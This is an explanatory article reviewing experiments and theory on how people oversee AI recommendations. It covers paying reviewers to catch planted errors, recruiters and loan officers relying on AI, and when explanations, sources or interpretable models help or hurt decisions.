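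Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. Let *p* be the AI's error rate. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct decisions, the expected payment per case must be at least

C ÷ p

where C is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. More complicated rules, such as a bonus for a perfect batch, don't solve the problem as long as pay depends only on accuracy. The payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

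However, the minimum they prove for such rules grows much more slowly. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, it is proportional to the logarithm of 1 ÷ p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1 ÷ p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. There may be no scheme that reaches this minimum, but an employer who designs the bonus well may be able to avoid much of the cost in the example.

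In the example, the bank spends most of the money rewarding the officer for decisions that the AI got right without her. Yin and colleagues propose paying her for catching planted errors instead. The bank could show her a wrong recommendation in 5% of cases, using files whose right answer it already knows, and pay her €60 for each error she corrects. Checking a file then earns her 5% × €60 = €3 on average, however accurate the AI is. The bonuses cost the bank about €3 per case instead of €3,000.

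The planted cases take up some of the reviewer's time, and the scheme fails if she can recognise them. The bank could create them by altering the AI's recommendations, which is easy on a large scale but may produce errors that look artificial. It could instead use the AI's real past mistakes, which look natural, but a very accurate AI will have made few.

These results come from a theoretical model in which the worker cares only about pay and effort, whereas a doctor may also care about her patients and her licence. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative argues that professional norms alone will not keep people attentive when AI rarely fails, but it cites no measurements. It also says that a rational employer, instead of paying for vigilance, might delay adopting the better AI, let that AI decide alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

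### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

In his 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a less reliable AI keeps people engaged. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which candidates were good enough at mathematics to interview for a software job. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew which decisions were correct.

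The recruiters were randomly assigned to work without AI or with one of three kinds of recommendation. Two kinds came from prediction models that software engineers had built for an earlier study, one right in about 75% of cases and the other in about 85%. The third was always the right answer, presented as AI output. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was, and they practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

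| | AI alone | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Worse AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They also followed the AI's recommendations less often, in 53% of cases compared with 74%. They did not open significantly more sections of the applications, so it is less clear that they examined more evidence.

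The evidence that recruiters with the worse AI made better decisions than those with the better AI is weak. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* presents this as a clear result, but the difference in correct decisions was one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the worse AI had a larger advantage, of borderline significance (p between 0.05 and 0.06).

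Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reports a much larger difference. The better AI was right in 85% of cases on its own, but recruiters who used it were right in only 74%. They made about 106 more errors per 1,000 applications than the AI alone, and their time on those applications cost $210 at their average rate of about $40 an hour. On these figures, the employer should have let the better AI choose the candidates, unless a person could contribute something that the experiment did not measure. Even with the perfect AI, which the instructions described as right more than 99% of the time, recruiters made mistakes in about 15% of cases.

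Dell'Acqua explains his results with a model in which a person who makes the effort always finds the right answer. In that model, relying on an imperfect AI wastes a chance to correct it. The recruiters he studied were right only 72% of the time without AI, so more effort would probably not have helped them much. The argument for keeping people alert is stronger in jobs where they can recognise the AI's mistakes if they look.

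Collins also doubts that the differences in accuracy between the groups would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The instructions said that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have reacted to these words as well as to the AI's quality. If so, an employer could keep people more alert by describing a good AI more modestly, without having to make its recommendations worse.

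### Committing before seeing the recommendation

An employer can also have people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept a recommendation. A loan officer who has already written "refuse" has to notice when the AI recommends approving the loan, and she can't passively agree with it.

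*To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared cognitive forcing with simpler designs that showed people an explanation for the AI's recommendation. Cognitive forcing significantly reduced over-reliance, but people tended to trust and like a system less when its design helped them perform better. An employer who chooses the review screen that staff prefer may therefore get the one that makes it easiest to agree with the AI.

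The benefit also went mainly to people with a high "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard. Requiring all staff to commit to an answer first would take up everyone's time but help some of them much more than others.

Reducing over-reliance on AI may not improve decisions, because people may also keep their first answer when the AI is right. In the 2025 trial of diagnostic problems, clinicians who gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's opinion scored three percentage points lower than those who saw the AI's first.

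If people would judge each case independently anyway, having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation adds only the seconds it takes to record that answer. If they would normally use the recommendation as a shortcut, they lose most of the time it saves. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to judge an application herself but only two to check a recommendation. At €36 an hour, the three extra minutes cost €1.80 per case. If each error costs €500, committing first has to prevent about four more errors per 1,000 cases than checking does to pay for itself. That is plausible if the AI makes 100 errors in those cases, but impossible if it makes only one.

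## What explanations cost to read and when they help catch errors

Showing people an explanation with each recommendation demands less of them than asking them to give their own answer first. If the AI's reasons make no sense, they may notice that its recommendation is wrong. Explanations help only if people read them, if reading them reveals errors, and if catching those errors is worth the time.

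Reading an explanation is often worth the time. At €36 an hour, each second of a loan officer's time costs one cent, so an explanation that takes her 12 seconds to read adds €120 per 1,000 applications. If an error costs the bank €500, the explanation pays for itself by preventing one error in about 4,000 applications, but if an error costs only €1, it has to prevent 120 per 1,000. It is much less certain that people read explanations, or that reading them reveals errors.

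### How closely people read

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that many people hardly read AI explanations. Their 283 online participants predicted whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out, using data such as grades, credits and tuition debts. For each of 15 students, participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then gave a final answer. The AI's suggestion was correct for 11 of the 15 students (73%).

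One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw which facts about the student had counted most, shown as highlights in the data table, a bar chart or text. Compared with no explanation, people took 1.9 times as long over their final answer with highlights, 3.2 times with a bar chart and 4.0 times with text. The researchers' baseline was about 4 seconds, so these times are roughly 8, 13 and 16 seconds.

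Even so, most people did not read every word. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one of the text and bar-chart explanations, and 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed it. That figure probably exaggerates how little people read in general, because the instruction was in the explanation for the easiest student, whom everyone had already judged correctly, and the AI agreed with them. People generally spent about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with their first one. This saves time, but people who make the same mistake as the AI are unlikely to read the explanation that might reveal it.

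With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly below the AI's own 73%. Final answers that took less than 2 seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. This does not show that thinking longer made the answers worse, because people may have spent more time on students who were harder to judge.

When the AI disagreed with their first answer, participants switched in 48% of cases where the AI was right and 34% where it was wrong. They switched much more often when they had a text explanation. But with text explanations, participants with no AI experience switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73%) as when it was right (77%).

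Spillner and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because they had set out to study trust and ran it only after the short reading times surprised them. The text and bar-chart groups also took part in a later round with a different AI, which may account for some of the differences between formats.

People read more of the evidence when it is easy to open. In an experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), *Show me the evidence*, 208 people saw a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. They could open two evidence documents in the same window and had up to five minutes per claim. Overall, 64% opened both documents for every claim, including 83% of those who saw no explanation from the model and 55% to 57% of those who did. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, but they made no significant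 difference to how often people used the model's verdicts, whether right or wrong.

Links to outside websites get less attention. In an August 2024 experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 189 of 308 participants never clicked any of the sources that came with a language model's answers.

### When checking is worth the effort

People who skip an explanation may be making a sensible choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against how much they value a right answer. They check when checking takes less effort than doing the task themselves and the stakes justify it. Otherwise they accept the AI's answer or ignore the AI.

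The researchers tested this by asking people to find which of a maze's four exits was the real one. In an invented example, the AI names the wrong exit in 20% of mazes and a wrong answer costs the person €10, so accepting the AI's answer unchecked costs her €2 on average. Solving a hard maze herself takes €3 worth of effort. If the AI shows its route, she can trace it and only has to solve the maze herself when the route fails, which adds an average of 20% × €3 = €0.60 to the effort of tracing.

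| Situation | Accept unchecked | Trace the route first | Solve alone | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze, no route | €2.00 | – | €3.00 | Accept |
| Hard maze, route drawn in (€0.50 to trace) | €2.00 | €1.10 | €3.00 | Trace |
| Hard maze, route in words (€2.50 to trace) | €2.00 | €3.10 | €3.00 | Accept |
| Easy maze, route drawn in (€0.30 to trace, €0.40 to solve) | €2.00 | €0.38 | €0.40 | Trace or solve |
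| Hard maze, no route, a wrong answer costs €20 | €4.00 | – | €3.00 | Solve |

A drawn route helps in the hard maze because it makes checking the answer easier than accepting it blindly. In the easy maze it changes little, since the person would have solved the maze and caught the error anyway.

The five experiments, with 731 participants and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time, mostly followed this pattern. Drawn routes reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes but not in the smallest or, contrary to the researchers' expectations, in medium-sized ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" left over-reliance about as high as the AI's answer alone did. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance. Participants were willing to give up about 19 more credits of pay, out of 100, for a drawn route than for written directions.

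When the AI was wrong, its route always went through a wall. In one version, the route turned blue from that point on, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. People can therefore avoid over-reliance completely if the error is obvious enough. However, real explanations rarely highlight the AI's mistakes, and Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to high-stakes work or imperfect explanations.

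For a bank, this suggests that explanations help most with long, complicated files that an officer would otherwise approve without reading. They add little to a one-page application that she can judge in a minute.

### Explanations that people can verify

A route drawn through a maze lets anyone confirm the answer by tracing it to the exit, which most explanations don't allow. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper compares the maze to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check.

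A list of the features that influenced a recommendation does not show whether the recommendation is right. Suppose an AI recommends refusing a loan and lists a missed payment, high debts and a short time in the job. The loan officer can confirm that all three are true and still not know whether the applicant would repay. She may trust a wrong recommendation because the list looks sensible, or have to judge the application from scratch because the list looks odd, even though the recommendation may be right.

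She can verify some of the facts behind a prediction about the future, though no explanation could let her verify the prediction completely. For example, if the system shows her the line in the bank statement where it found the missed payment, she can see within seconds whether the bank caused it.

How much explanation is enough depends on the question. A route to one exit proves that the exit can be reached, but not that it is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit to verify which is nearest. A route through a wall shows that the AI's reasoning failed, but another route to the same exit may exist.

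An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the AI reached its answer. A route drawn afterwards by a separate program would be just as easy to trace. Fok and Weld therefore consider it more important, for a single decision, that an explanation helps people verify the answer than that it accurately describes the model's workings. Such accuracy may still matter for debugging the model or learning how it tends to behave over time.

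Fok and Weld support their argument with a list of 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that explanations allowed verification in five of these, and all five showed synergy. Of the other tasks, 21 showed no synergy, and in the remaining three people also achieved it without explanations, when they saw only the AI's answers and its confidence. The split is striking, but the results were already public when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. A stronger test would classify the explanations before anyone knew the results.

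Their argument leads to a practical definition. Explanation quality is how well an explanation helps a person tell right recommendations from wrong ones, given the time it takes to use. Measuring it requires the share of wrong recommendations that people correct, the share of right ones that they accept, and the time per case, each with and without the explanation. The explanation then lowers the oversight cost per case by

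(extra errors prevented − extra errors added) × cost of an error − extra time × wage

Overall accuracy alone can be misleading. If an AI is right 90% of the time, an explanation that persuades people to follow it more often will make them more accurate without making them better at spotting its mistakes. The employer could have had the same gain more cheaply by letting the AI decide.

### The average effect of explanations

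Pooled evidence from older systems shows that explanations have almost no average benefit. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 11 comparisons, with 999 observations, between people who saw only an AI's prediction and people who also saw an explanation. Explanations improved performance by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. The larger meta-analysis of 106 experiments also found no significant effect.

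People with both predictions and explanations did 0.59 standard deviations better than people working alone, but the predictions alone may account for nearly all of that gain.

Effects vary widely around the average. Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie between −0.59 and 0.74, so some explanations may help a good deal and others may do real harm. Their sample cannot show which features account for this variation. They also count displays of the AI's confidence as explanations, and most of the explanations in the sample, such as highlighted words or lists of important features, do not let people verify an answer.

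### Explanations and sources from language models

Language models can write an argument for each answer, which may be easier to check than a list of features. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a large benefit in one task and none in another.

Explanations did not improve accuracy on visual puzzles in which people had to find the missing panel of a pattern. In the first experiment, 27 people solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, either in words from a language model or as a heatmap of the image, they solved 48.8% but were more confident.

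The other task used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was a version of ChatGPT-5, and the researchers chose questions so that it answered six out of ten correctly.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With the AI's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
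| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI's explanations were high quality by the definition above, since people accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. People who read them also scored higher than the AI's own 60%. Cohen and colleagues did not test people alone on these questions, so the result does not prove synergy. Each group also had only 20 people.

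The contrast may arise because readers can check a logical argument step by step against the wording of the question, while they have to match a verbal description of a visual pattern to the picture, much like written directions for a maze. This can't fully explain the contrast, because the experts' arguments helped much less than the AI's.

The original text can be a better check on an AI's answer than an argument for it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. People could consult the full article, three passages that a search program had picked out, or a language model's explanation of the answer. The two middle columns below are approximate because they are derived from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates.

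| What people could consult | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 74% | 91% | 85.7% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 81% | 84% | 83.1% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 40% | 98% | 80.8% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, but the explanation group caught significantly fewer of the wrong answers. Replacing explanations with passages would add about two hours of work per 1,000 answers, or $25 at the participants' pay of $12 an hour. People would then catch about 120 more wrong answers but reject about 100 more right ones. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In a medical database, a false entry could cost far more than rechecking a correct one.

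The researchers had told the model to justify every answer, even wrong ones, which put these explanations at a disadvantage. A model that looked for evidence on both sides might do better. For answers that were lists or summaries, which draw on several parts of the text, people with the full article were more accurate than those with an explanation. Short extracts may leave out what a reader needs to check such answers.

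The 2024 experiment with clickable sources allows a similar comparison. Participants answered yes-or-no or either-or questions using prepared responses from GPT-4o, half of which were wrong. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.

| Response included | Accuracy when AI was right | Accuracy when AI was wrong | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 58 |
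| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 64 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 79 |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 82 |

People took about 21 seconds longer per question when the AI's answer came with sources than when they saw the answer alone. Over 1,000 questions, that adds 5.75 hours of work and yields 81 more correct answers, at about $1 per additional correct answer given the participants' average pay of $14.70 an hour. Much of the benefit may have come from the minority who opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they were shown sources but didn't open any, although more careful people may also have been more likely to open one.

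Explanations were quicker to use, but they raised accuracy only when the AI was right. If the AI had been right on 90% of questions and people had reacted in the same way, those with explanations would have scored 72% and those with sources 69%, both below the 90% the AI would have scored alone. Explanations would then look like the better design, even though people with sources would still have caught almost twice as many of the AI's errors.

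In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved people's decisions, but mainly because people followed the AI more often, whether or not it was right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations from a language model also made people rely on the AI more, largely when its predictions were wrong, and accuracy hardly changed.

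The layout of an explanation can make errors easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people checked a language model's reasoning either as plain text or in interactive formats, including a graph of the steps. They judged the reasoning more accurately with the interactive formats and were no slower. But some errors are hard to see in any written argument. Readers in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) seldom noticed when a step was missing, perhaps because they filled the gap themselves.

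### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

Many evaluations ask people whether an explanation was clear, helpful or trustworthy, but those ratings don't measure its quality. In the 2024 experiment, people rated on a seven-point scale how well each response justified its answer. Adding an explanation raised the average rating to 5.5 whether the answer was right or wrong, from 2.6 for right answers and 2.8 for wrong ones.

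The participants who checked extracted answers using an explanation caught the fewest errors but trusted the AI most, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1 for those with the full article. Warren and colleagues' participants rated the language model's explanations as more helpful than its verdict alone, but were no more selective about when to follow its verdicts. On the LSAT questions, however, the AI's explanations received the highest ratings and also led to the best answers.

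Researchers who collect only ratings cannot distinguish these situations. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations from a language model increased people's trust, almost entirely because people felt they understood the AI better. The increase would be welcome if they did understand it better, but a fluent explanation of a wrong answer could have the same effect. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* and note that researchers still have no agreed framework for evaluating explanations.

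An employer can measure quality directly by giving staff cases with known answers, some with the explanation and some without. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, 1,000 ordinary cases will contain about ten wrong recommendations, too few to tell whether an explanation raises the share that staff catch from 40% to 60%. The employer would need to plant a few hundred errors.

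## When explanations and transparent models make decisions worse

An employer who plants such errors may find that staff catch fewer of them with an explanation than without one. Experiments suggest three causes. People who can see how a model works may overestimate their understanding and overrule the model too often. They may accept a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected because it comes with a written reason. Details of the model's workings may also distract them from something odd about the case. The first cause makes people rely on the model too little and the other two make them rely on it too much, so a remedy for one can make another worse.

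### Misplaced confidence at a fashion company

At Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, allocators decide how many of each product to send to each store. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared two models there in a field experiment, reported in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. For half of the decisions, allocators saw recommendations from an interpretable model, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they saw recommendations from a machine-learning model they could not interpret, which used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays.

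Allocators accepted the black-box model's recommendations more often than the interpretable model's, and made better decisions with it. The black-box model's better performance was only part of the reason. Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that even where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the interpretable one led to more frequent stockouts, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

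To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. When the interpretable model recommended something surprising, allocators looked for the cause, made up a story that connected the inputs to the output, and used that story as grounds for overruling the recommendation. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, in which people reject an interpretable model's recommendation because they mistakenly believe they understand the process behind it.

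Suppose a store sold 2, 4 and 9 handbags in the last three weeks, and the model weights those weeks 20%, 30% and 50%. It recommends 0.4 + 1.2 + 4.5 = 6.1, or about six bags. The allocator finds this high, sees that most of it comes from the 9 and assumes that a group of tourists came in that week. She replaces the 9 with a 4, gets 3.6 and sends four bags. If the bag is instead becoming popular, the store runs out. With a black-box model, she would have seen only the recommendation of six bags and had no sales figure to replace.

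The loan officer who added back the points for a missed payment made the same kind of correction, but she knew the bank was at fault, while the allocator was only guessing about the tourists. An interpretable model makes both corrections equally easy, so it helps most when people have private information and can tell it apart from a plausible guess.

Allocators also had reason to trust the black-box model because they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. DeStefano and colleagues call this "social proofing the algorithm". People who are unsure what to do often follow others they believe are better informed, and allocators were very unsure about demand.

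The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from hiding the model's workings. Brown reports that the researchers think both the colleagues' involvement and the inability to question the model were necessary. Separating the two would require an interpretable model that colleagues had also tested. For an employer, involving a few respected staff in testing is a fixed cost that may be small compared with the cost of months of bad overrides. But it probably also makes people accept the model's wrong recommendations more often, so it is worthwhile only if the model is better than they are.

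### Persuasion in the screening of innovations

Written reasons can have the opposite effect and make people too willing to agree. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage* with MIT Solve, which runs yearly competitions for social ventures. Its staff normally screen out about half the submissions before outside judges see the rest. Between April and June 2024, 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 students and recent graduates screened 48 submissions to a competition on fair access to health care.

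OpenAI's GPT-4 assessed each submission on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the applicants had at least built a prototype, and two were matters of opinion, such as whether the submission was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48 submissions. The researchers had set its passing score to match the organisers' wish to reject more than half, and they describe the exact cut-off as somewhat arbitrary.

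Each person worked in two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's verdicts alone, and GPT-4's verdicts with a short written reason for each. Everyone could read the full application, with a timer set to two and a half minutes per submission. The table shows the share of submissions that people passed.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
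| Fail on a factual criterion | 40.7% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Fail on a matter of opinion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

GPT-4's explanations made a difference only when it rejected a submission on a matter of opinion. A screener can check whether an application includes a prototype, but can't verify in the same way that an idea isn't good enough. In interviews, staff said people tend to give a submission the benefit of the doubt when they have no clear reason to reject it. A fluent explanation may give them that reason, whether or not it is a good one.

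Greater strictness was not necessarily a mistake, because without AI people passed 68% of submissions, more than MIT Solve can usually take forward. They passed 62% when shown only the AI's verdicts and 57% when also shown its reasons. Which submissions they turned down is more important, and the evidence on this favours leaving the reasons out. Lane and colleagues compared people's choices with outside judges' ratings and found that those who saw only the verdicts selected better submissions than either of the other groups.

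Later versions of the study differ on whether people given GPT-4's verdicts with reasons still did better than people without AI. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it. A 2026 version compared people's decisions with the judgement of four experts. According to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the technology firm Okoone, verdicts alone brought people closer to the experts, but adding reasons removed that improvement. In all versions, verdicts with reasons did no better than verdicts alone.

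The 2026 version also looks at "productive overrides", in which a person checks a wrong recommendation and corrects it. Okoone reports that giving people reasons for the recommendations made these overrides less common, especially when the model recommended rejection. People then advanced fewer ideas that the experts would have rejected, but they also rejected substantially more that the experts would have advanced. The 2025 conference version similarly warns that reasons may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential.

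Whether such a shift loses money depends on how much each type of error costs. Suppose that, per 1,000 submissions, reasons lead people to reject 60 more bad ideas and 40 more good ones. They make 20 fewer errors overall. But if each bad idea would have wasted $100 of a judge's time and each good one is worth $2,000 to the competition, the extra rejections save $6,000 and lose $80,000. In fraud detection, the same shift could save money because a missed fraud can cost much more than a second look at an honest customer.

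Records of mouse clicks give a hint of how people used the reasons. When GPT-4 rejected a submission on a matter of opinion without giving reasons, people who clicked more were more likely to reject it too. The researchers suggest that these people were searching the submission for the reason themselves, and that people who were given one had less need to look. This would resemble the fact-checking experiment in which explanations seemed to replace some of the reading. When GPT-4 rejected a submission on a matter of fact and gave reasons, people who clicked more were more likely to override it. They may have been checking carefully, or they may have already disagreed and been looking for arguments on their side.

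### Stronger wording and reliance

The May 2026 experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* gives little support to the idea that rhetoric is the main problem, which an employer could fix by asking the model for plainer explanations. The 320 online participants used a table of facts about a person to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. They also saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

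People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. Persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect, and the increase tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Receiving any explanation therefore seems to have mattered more than how forceful it was.

Accuracy did not change measurably. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that explanations made people follow wrong predictions more often, by at least as much as right ones. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so if people followed both kinds of prediction 5 percentage points more often, their accuracy would rise by 70% × 5 = 3.5 points and fall by 30% × 5 = 1.5 points, a net gain of 2 points. For accuracy to stay the same, the increase would have to be more than twice as large for wrong predictions. With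 only 40 people for each kind of explanation in each task, the experiment could easily have missed a 2-point change in either direction. The evidence that people relied on the model more is stronger than the evidence that they became worse at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones, which needs a direct test.

Participants learned the correct answer after every case. If explanations become useful once people get feedback, as Berger and colleagues' reanalysis suggested, they could have helped here. But six practice cases and 20 real ones may have been too few to learn from.

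People also took much longer to decide after seeing extremely persuasive explanations. This measurement excludes the time they spent reading as the words appeared, because timing started only when the full text was on the screen.

### Overload from a model's workings

People can miss a model's large mistakes even when the cause is on their screen. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. This simple statistical model adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of a feature, such as $1,000 for each square foot.

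Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. In most of the experiments, the model also used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception. Because the model's advice was the same, differences between the groups came from how the screen presented the model.

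The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it added $1.05 million for the bathrooms in a one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment. Participants who were shown the model's workings could see the $350,000 figure and could have noticed that nobody would pay that much for a third bathroom in such a small home. But in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they corrected the inflated price less than participants who saw only the prediction. The same happened with another 750 people when the researchers scaled prices down to typical US levels.

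People who saw the workings of a two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict for ordinary apartments. But they did not follow its predictions more closely than others did, even though accepting them would have made their own estimates more accurate on average. Being able to reproduce a model's calculation evidently doesn't help people judge when to trust the result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. The extra numbers might have distracted people from an unusual layout. People might also have anchored on their own guesses, because in the first two experiments they had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it, and that guess could have pulled their later estimate towards it. People who knew how the model worked correctly guessed that it would predict a high price, while the others assumed that it would allow for the odd layout and guessed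 too low.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, didn't ask for this guess. People who saw the workings still corrected the model less, so anchoring on their own guess can't be the whole explanation. Some participants also saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and seeing the workings no longer made a significant difference. This fits the idea of overload, but the message also asked people to take the layout into account, not just to notice it.

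Transparency also did no detectable harm in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price before they learned that a model existed. Judging the apartments alone may have given them time to notice the unusual ones. Like other designs that make people commit to an answer first, this adds review time. A warning adds much less because staff see it only on unusual cases, but somebody has to build a program that recognises those cases. In the experiment, the researchers had picked the apartments themselves. They also suggest hiding a model's workings until the user asks for them, but they did not test this.

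The evidence of harm comes from a few very odd apartments in a single task, and the researchers invented the oddest ones. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw how the model worked did not stay significantly closer to its prediction in the first three experiments. Overload is probably a problem mainly in rare cases with very unusual features, which may also be the cases where an employer most needs a person.

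### Where transparency has helped

Other experiments have found that explanations improve decisions. The persuasion paper cites a 2024 experiment by Leichtmann and colleagues in which people at a public art festival made better decisions in a mushroom-picking task when they had explanations. The AI's arguments also helped people with the LSAT questions.

Zara's experience was nearly the opposite of Tapestry's. According to IESE Business School, easier-to-interpret revenue feedback led the managers who had overridden Zara's pricing system most to follow it more often. But Tapestry's interpretable model let allocators question the calculation, while Zara's feedback showed managers how well their prices were doing. Staff who tend to rewrite a formula may benefit more from seeing how much revenue their changes lose.

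### Deciding a case and auditing a model

A user deciding one case and an auditor looking for faults in the model need different information. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acted as auditors when they designed their odd apartments. They saw from the $350,000 the model added for each bathroom that it would value extra bathrooms far too highly. Participants saw the same figure but failed to use it. The researchers write that analyzing the model in such detail would have been harder if it had been a black box.

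With no customer waiting, an auditor has time to study the whole model and try extreme inputs. She can check whether the model uses race or a close substitute for it. If she finds a fault, the developer can correct it for every future case, whereas a user who notices the same fault can correct only one decision.

The costs differ as well. If officers spend 12 seconds looking at a model's workings for each of 100,000 loan applications, the bank pays €12,000 for their time at €36 an hour. An auditor who studies the model for 40 hours at €100 an hour costs €4,000, however many applications come in. The bank could therefore give the workings to the auditor and show officers only the recommendation.

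Hiding all of a model's workings would make it harder for officers with private information to correct a score. It may also conflict with the AI Act's coming rule that overseers of high-risk systems must be able to interpret the output. Letting officers open the workings when they have a specific question would still allow them to make corrections, without filling every screen with numbers.

### Whether training protects people

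Professional experience did not prevent overconfident troubleshooting among Tapestry's allocators, who were making decisions they make every day. Their experience may even have encouraged it, because people who know a business well can more easily think of a story to explain a surprising number.

In the innovation experiment, GPT-4's reasons for rejecting a submission influenced experts about as much as non-experts, but its reasons for passing one influenced non-experts more. Lane and colleagues suggest that resisting a persuasive AI takes a separate skill, which they call AI interaction expertise. It includes asking the right follow-up questions and verifying the AI's claims. The experiment's support for this idea comes mainly from the click records. Boussioux says in the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat* that people can learn the skill, but the experiment did not test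 such training.

Explanations may help doctors judge how sure to be. DHInsights reports on an experiment in which a language model's explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate than its predictions alone, but the physicians' confidence corresponded better to whether they were right. A doctor who knows she is unsure can order another test or ask a colleague, which could prevent errors that a single yes-or-no answer doesn't capture.

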